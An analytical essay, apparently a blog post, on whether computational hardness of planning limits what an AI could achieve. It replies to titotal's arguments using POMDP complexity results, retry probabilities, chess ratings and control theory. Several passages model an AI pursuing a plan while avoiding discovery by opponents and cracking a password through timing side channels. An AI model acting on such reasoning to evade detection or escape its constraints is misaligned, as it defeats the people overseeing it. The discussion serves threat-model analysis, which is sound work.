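Planning with partial clues appears to be harder than planning with none. A planner who will see no clues has to choose only one sequence of actions, while one who expects clues has to decide what to do after every possible series of them. The clues can't make the best plan worse, because the planner could ignore them, but they make that plan harder to find.

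Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that even with unlimited computing in advance, a planner most likely can't follow the best plan efficiently as events unfold. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* adds that, for several versions of this planning problem, efficient methods probably can't even guarantee a plan within a fixed factor of the best.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become uncomputable. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan has a chance of success above a given threshold. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* explains the intuition: even with finitely many states, there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to them, and the planner might have to search through infinitely many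 plans. This matters less to a planner with a deadline of, say, 20 steps, because the number of plans that short is finite.

These results concern the worst case. Planning can be much easier with better observations, as Noah Golowich and colleagues proved in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022). Dobson and colleagues have now weakened the condition this result requires. They assume that some rule, using only the latest signal, guesses the state correctly with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state is.

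If that probability is one half, the chance that at least one of the last ten guesses was right is 99.9%. After a correct guess, the planner could ignore everything that came before. It can't tell which guess was correct, so it tracks the probability that the last correct one was one step ago, two steps ago and so on. This takes far less memory than storing every possible history, and it is enough to find a nearly optimal plan.

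The time this takes grows roughly like K^(log K), slower than exponential growth but faster than any polynomial. When K is 1,000, that is about 10^30. Golowich and colleagues argue that no method could do much better, but they assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven, so a much faster method may still exist.

Dobson and colleagues note that people often can't change how a system behaves but can observe it better. Parents, for example, can't change how quickly a baby gets hungry, but they can measure how much milk it drinks. This gives them a fact they were missing and can make it easier to compute when to feed the baby next.

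### Plans that need trials

titotal uses the two barriers to argue that an AI could not carry out certain ambitious plans on the first try. If the AI can't calculate in advance whether a step will work, it has to experiment. Experiments take time to set up and run, some go wrong in ways that the AI can't undo, and each one gives opponents a chance to notice. titotal also argues that one incomputable step makes a whole plan incomputable.

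Even fairly reliable steps can add up to an unreliable plan. If a plan has five independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is

0.9^5 = 59%.

If the planner can try each step twice and the tries are independent, each step fails only 1% of the time, and the five-step plan succeeds with probability 0.99^5, or 95%. If one step allows only a single try, that probability falls to 86%.

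A planner can try again only if they notice the failure and still have the time, materials and freedom to do so. A programmer can run a faulty program repeatedly, but titotal's lock accepts only one guess. A second try also helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose that half of the 10% failures at each step come from a mistaken assumption that would ruin every try. Each step then succeeds within two tries 94.7% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds 76% of the time.

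The 59% figure also depends on the steps being independent. If the success of all five steps depends on the planner's understanding of the subject, they may succeed or fail together, and the plan could work 90% of the time. Anyone who multiplies probabilities should therefore ask how likely each step is to work once the earlier ones have worked, and should count every way of achieving it, because a planner who can't calculate one route may be able to use another.

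The argument is stronger for plans whose steps usually fail. If each of the five steps works 10% of the time, the chance that they all work on the first try is one in 100,000. A planner who can retry each step until it works will need about 50 tries on average, which takes about four years at a month per try. If each try carries a 2% risk that someone discovers and stops the plan, the chance of getting through 50 tries undetected is 36%.

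titotal is therefore right that needing trials can change both how long a plan takes and how likely it is to succeed. It doesn't follow that the plan is infeasible. People develop medicines and aircraft through years of trials, although nobody could have calculated the finished design in advance. How much the need for trials hinders a plan depends on how often they succeed, how long they take, and whether a failure prevents another attempt.

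### Winning without exact prediction

A planner can also succeed without predicting how events will unfold. One of titotal's readers wrote that they would not expect former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen to play a mathematically perfect game, but would still expect to lose to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views titotal's essay criticises, made a similar point about Garry Kasparov in 2008. Anyone who could predict every move Kasparov would make could play as well as he does, but a weaker player can still predict that Kasparov will win.

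We can predict the result of a chess game from the players' ratings, which are based on their past games. A player rated 800 points above their opponent should score about 99% of the available points. The stronger player also doesn't need to predict the opponent's exact moves, because they see each move before replying and many different continuations lead to a win.

Other contests lack these features. Every player, however capable, wins a third of the rounds on average against an opponent who uses dice to choose between rock, paper and scissors. In titotal's password question, only one of the possible guesses wins and the program gets no feedback before the game is over, so winning means predicting the password exactly.

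The chess example is therefore a good reply to the general claim that planners must predict exactly, but it doesn't show that a capable planner will win a given contest. Judging that requires knowing how many courses of action would succeed, how much the planner can learn along the way, and how much skill has mattered in similar contests.

### Control in place of prediction

Sometimes a planner can make a system predictable by altering it. If someone balances a rigid pendulum on its end, it will fall, and the direction depends on a tilt too small to measure. But if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright and returns to that position after a small push. For a simple pendulum of length L, the condition is

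a²ω² > 2gL,

where a is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is the speed of the shaking in radians per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way needs about 32 shakes a second. Fast enough shaking can also hold up a double pendulum, which has a second rod hanging from the first and normally moves chaotically. The operator only has to keep the shaking going and never needs to measure the tilt.

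Other controllers measure and correct as they go. In the pinball game described earlier, predicting 12 bounces required measuring the starting position to within an atom's width. Suppose the player could instead measure the ball's path to within a millimetre after each bounce and nudge it back on course. If each bounce multiplied errors by exactly five, the error after the next bounce would be at most 5 mm, however many bounces there had been.

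The player still needs information. According to a theorem in control theory, if errors grow by a factor of k at each step, a controller needs more than log₂ k bits per step to keep them within bounds. For pinball, that is 2.3 bits per bounce, the same as a forecaster needs. But the forecaster needs the bits for all 12 bounces before the first one, while the player can collect them during play by measuring with an ordinary ruler and reacting quickly.

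Control requires access to the system and enough power to change it. No one can adjust the atmosphere every hour to keep it on course, for example. Control also works only if the planner is free to choose the outcome. If the employee hadn't yet set the password, titotal's program might influence the choice by suggesting a way to make up a memorable password. Once the password is set, controlling what the employee does next doesn't reveal it.

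### What a proof of difficulty covers

A proof that a task is difficult applies only to the task as defined in the proof. One of titotal's readers pointed to attacks on cryptography that exploit how long a computer takes to respond, which the security proof may not have covered. Suppose a lock allows any number of guesses and checks a ten-character password one character at a time, stopping at the first mistake. The lock then takes slightly longer to reject a guess if its first character is right. An attacker who can measure the delay can find each character separately, in at most 10 × 62 = 620 guesses. The figure of 8.4 × 10^17 candidates was calculated correctly, but on the assumption that a wrong guess reveals only that it is wrong.

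The reader concluded that proving a problem intractable under one model means only that the AI has to step outside that model. titotal replied that one could defend any impossible plan this way, because each time someone shows that a plan would fail, its defender can say that a more intelligent planner would find another way. titotal argued that because some tasks are impossible, people who expect success have to show that a workable plan exists.

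titotal is right that the claim can't be tested while it covers every conceivable plan. Naming a type of plan makes it more useful. If someone says that the AI would look for timing differences in the lock, an engineer can measure the delays and remove them.

A forecast of success shouldn't require a complete plan, because records of similar cases can support a probability without one. A weaker chess player can't specify how Carlsen will win but is right to expect it, given the records of many similar games. Similarly, the history of software is good evidence that a complicated system contains unknown bugs, even before anyone finds one. The probability is less reliable when the task is unlike anything in the record.

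The number of alternatives matters only if the planner can try them. If there are 20 independent ways to reach a goal and each has a 5% chance of working, a planner who can try them all succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a planner who gets a single attempt. Showing that one of the 20 can't work lowers the first figure only to 62%. Ruling out success more generally requires an argument that covers many methods at once. The limit on the best first guess is such an argument. It covers every way of using the chat log, but not a program that finds another source of evidence.
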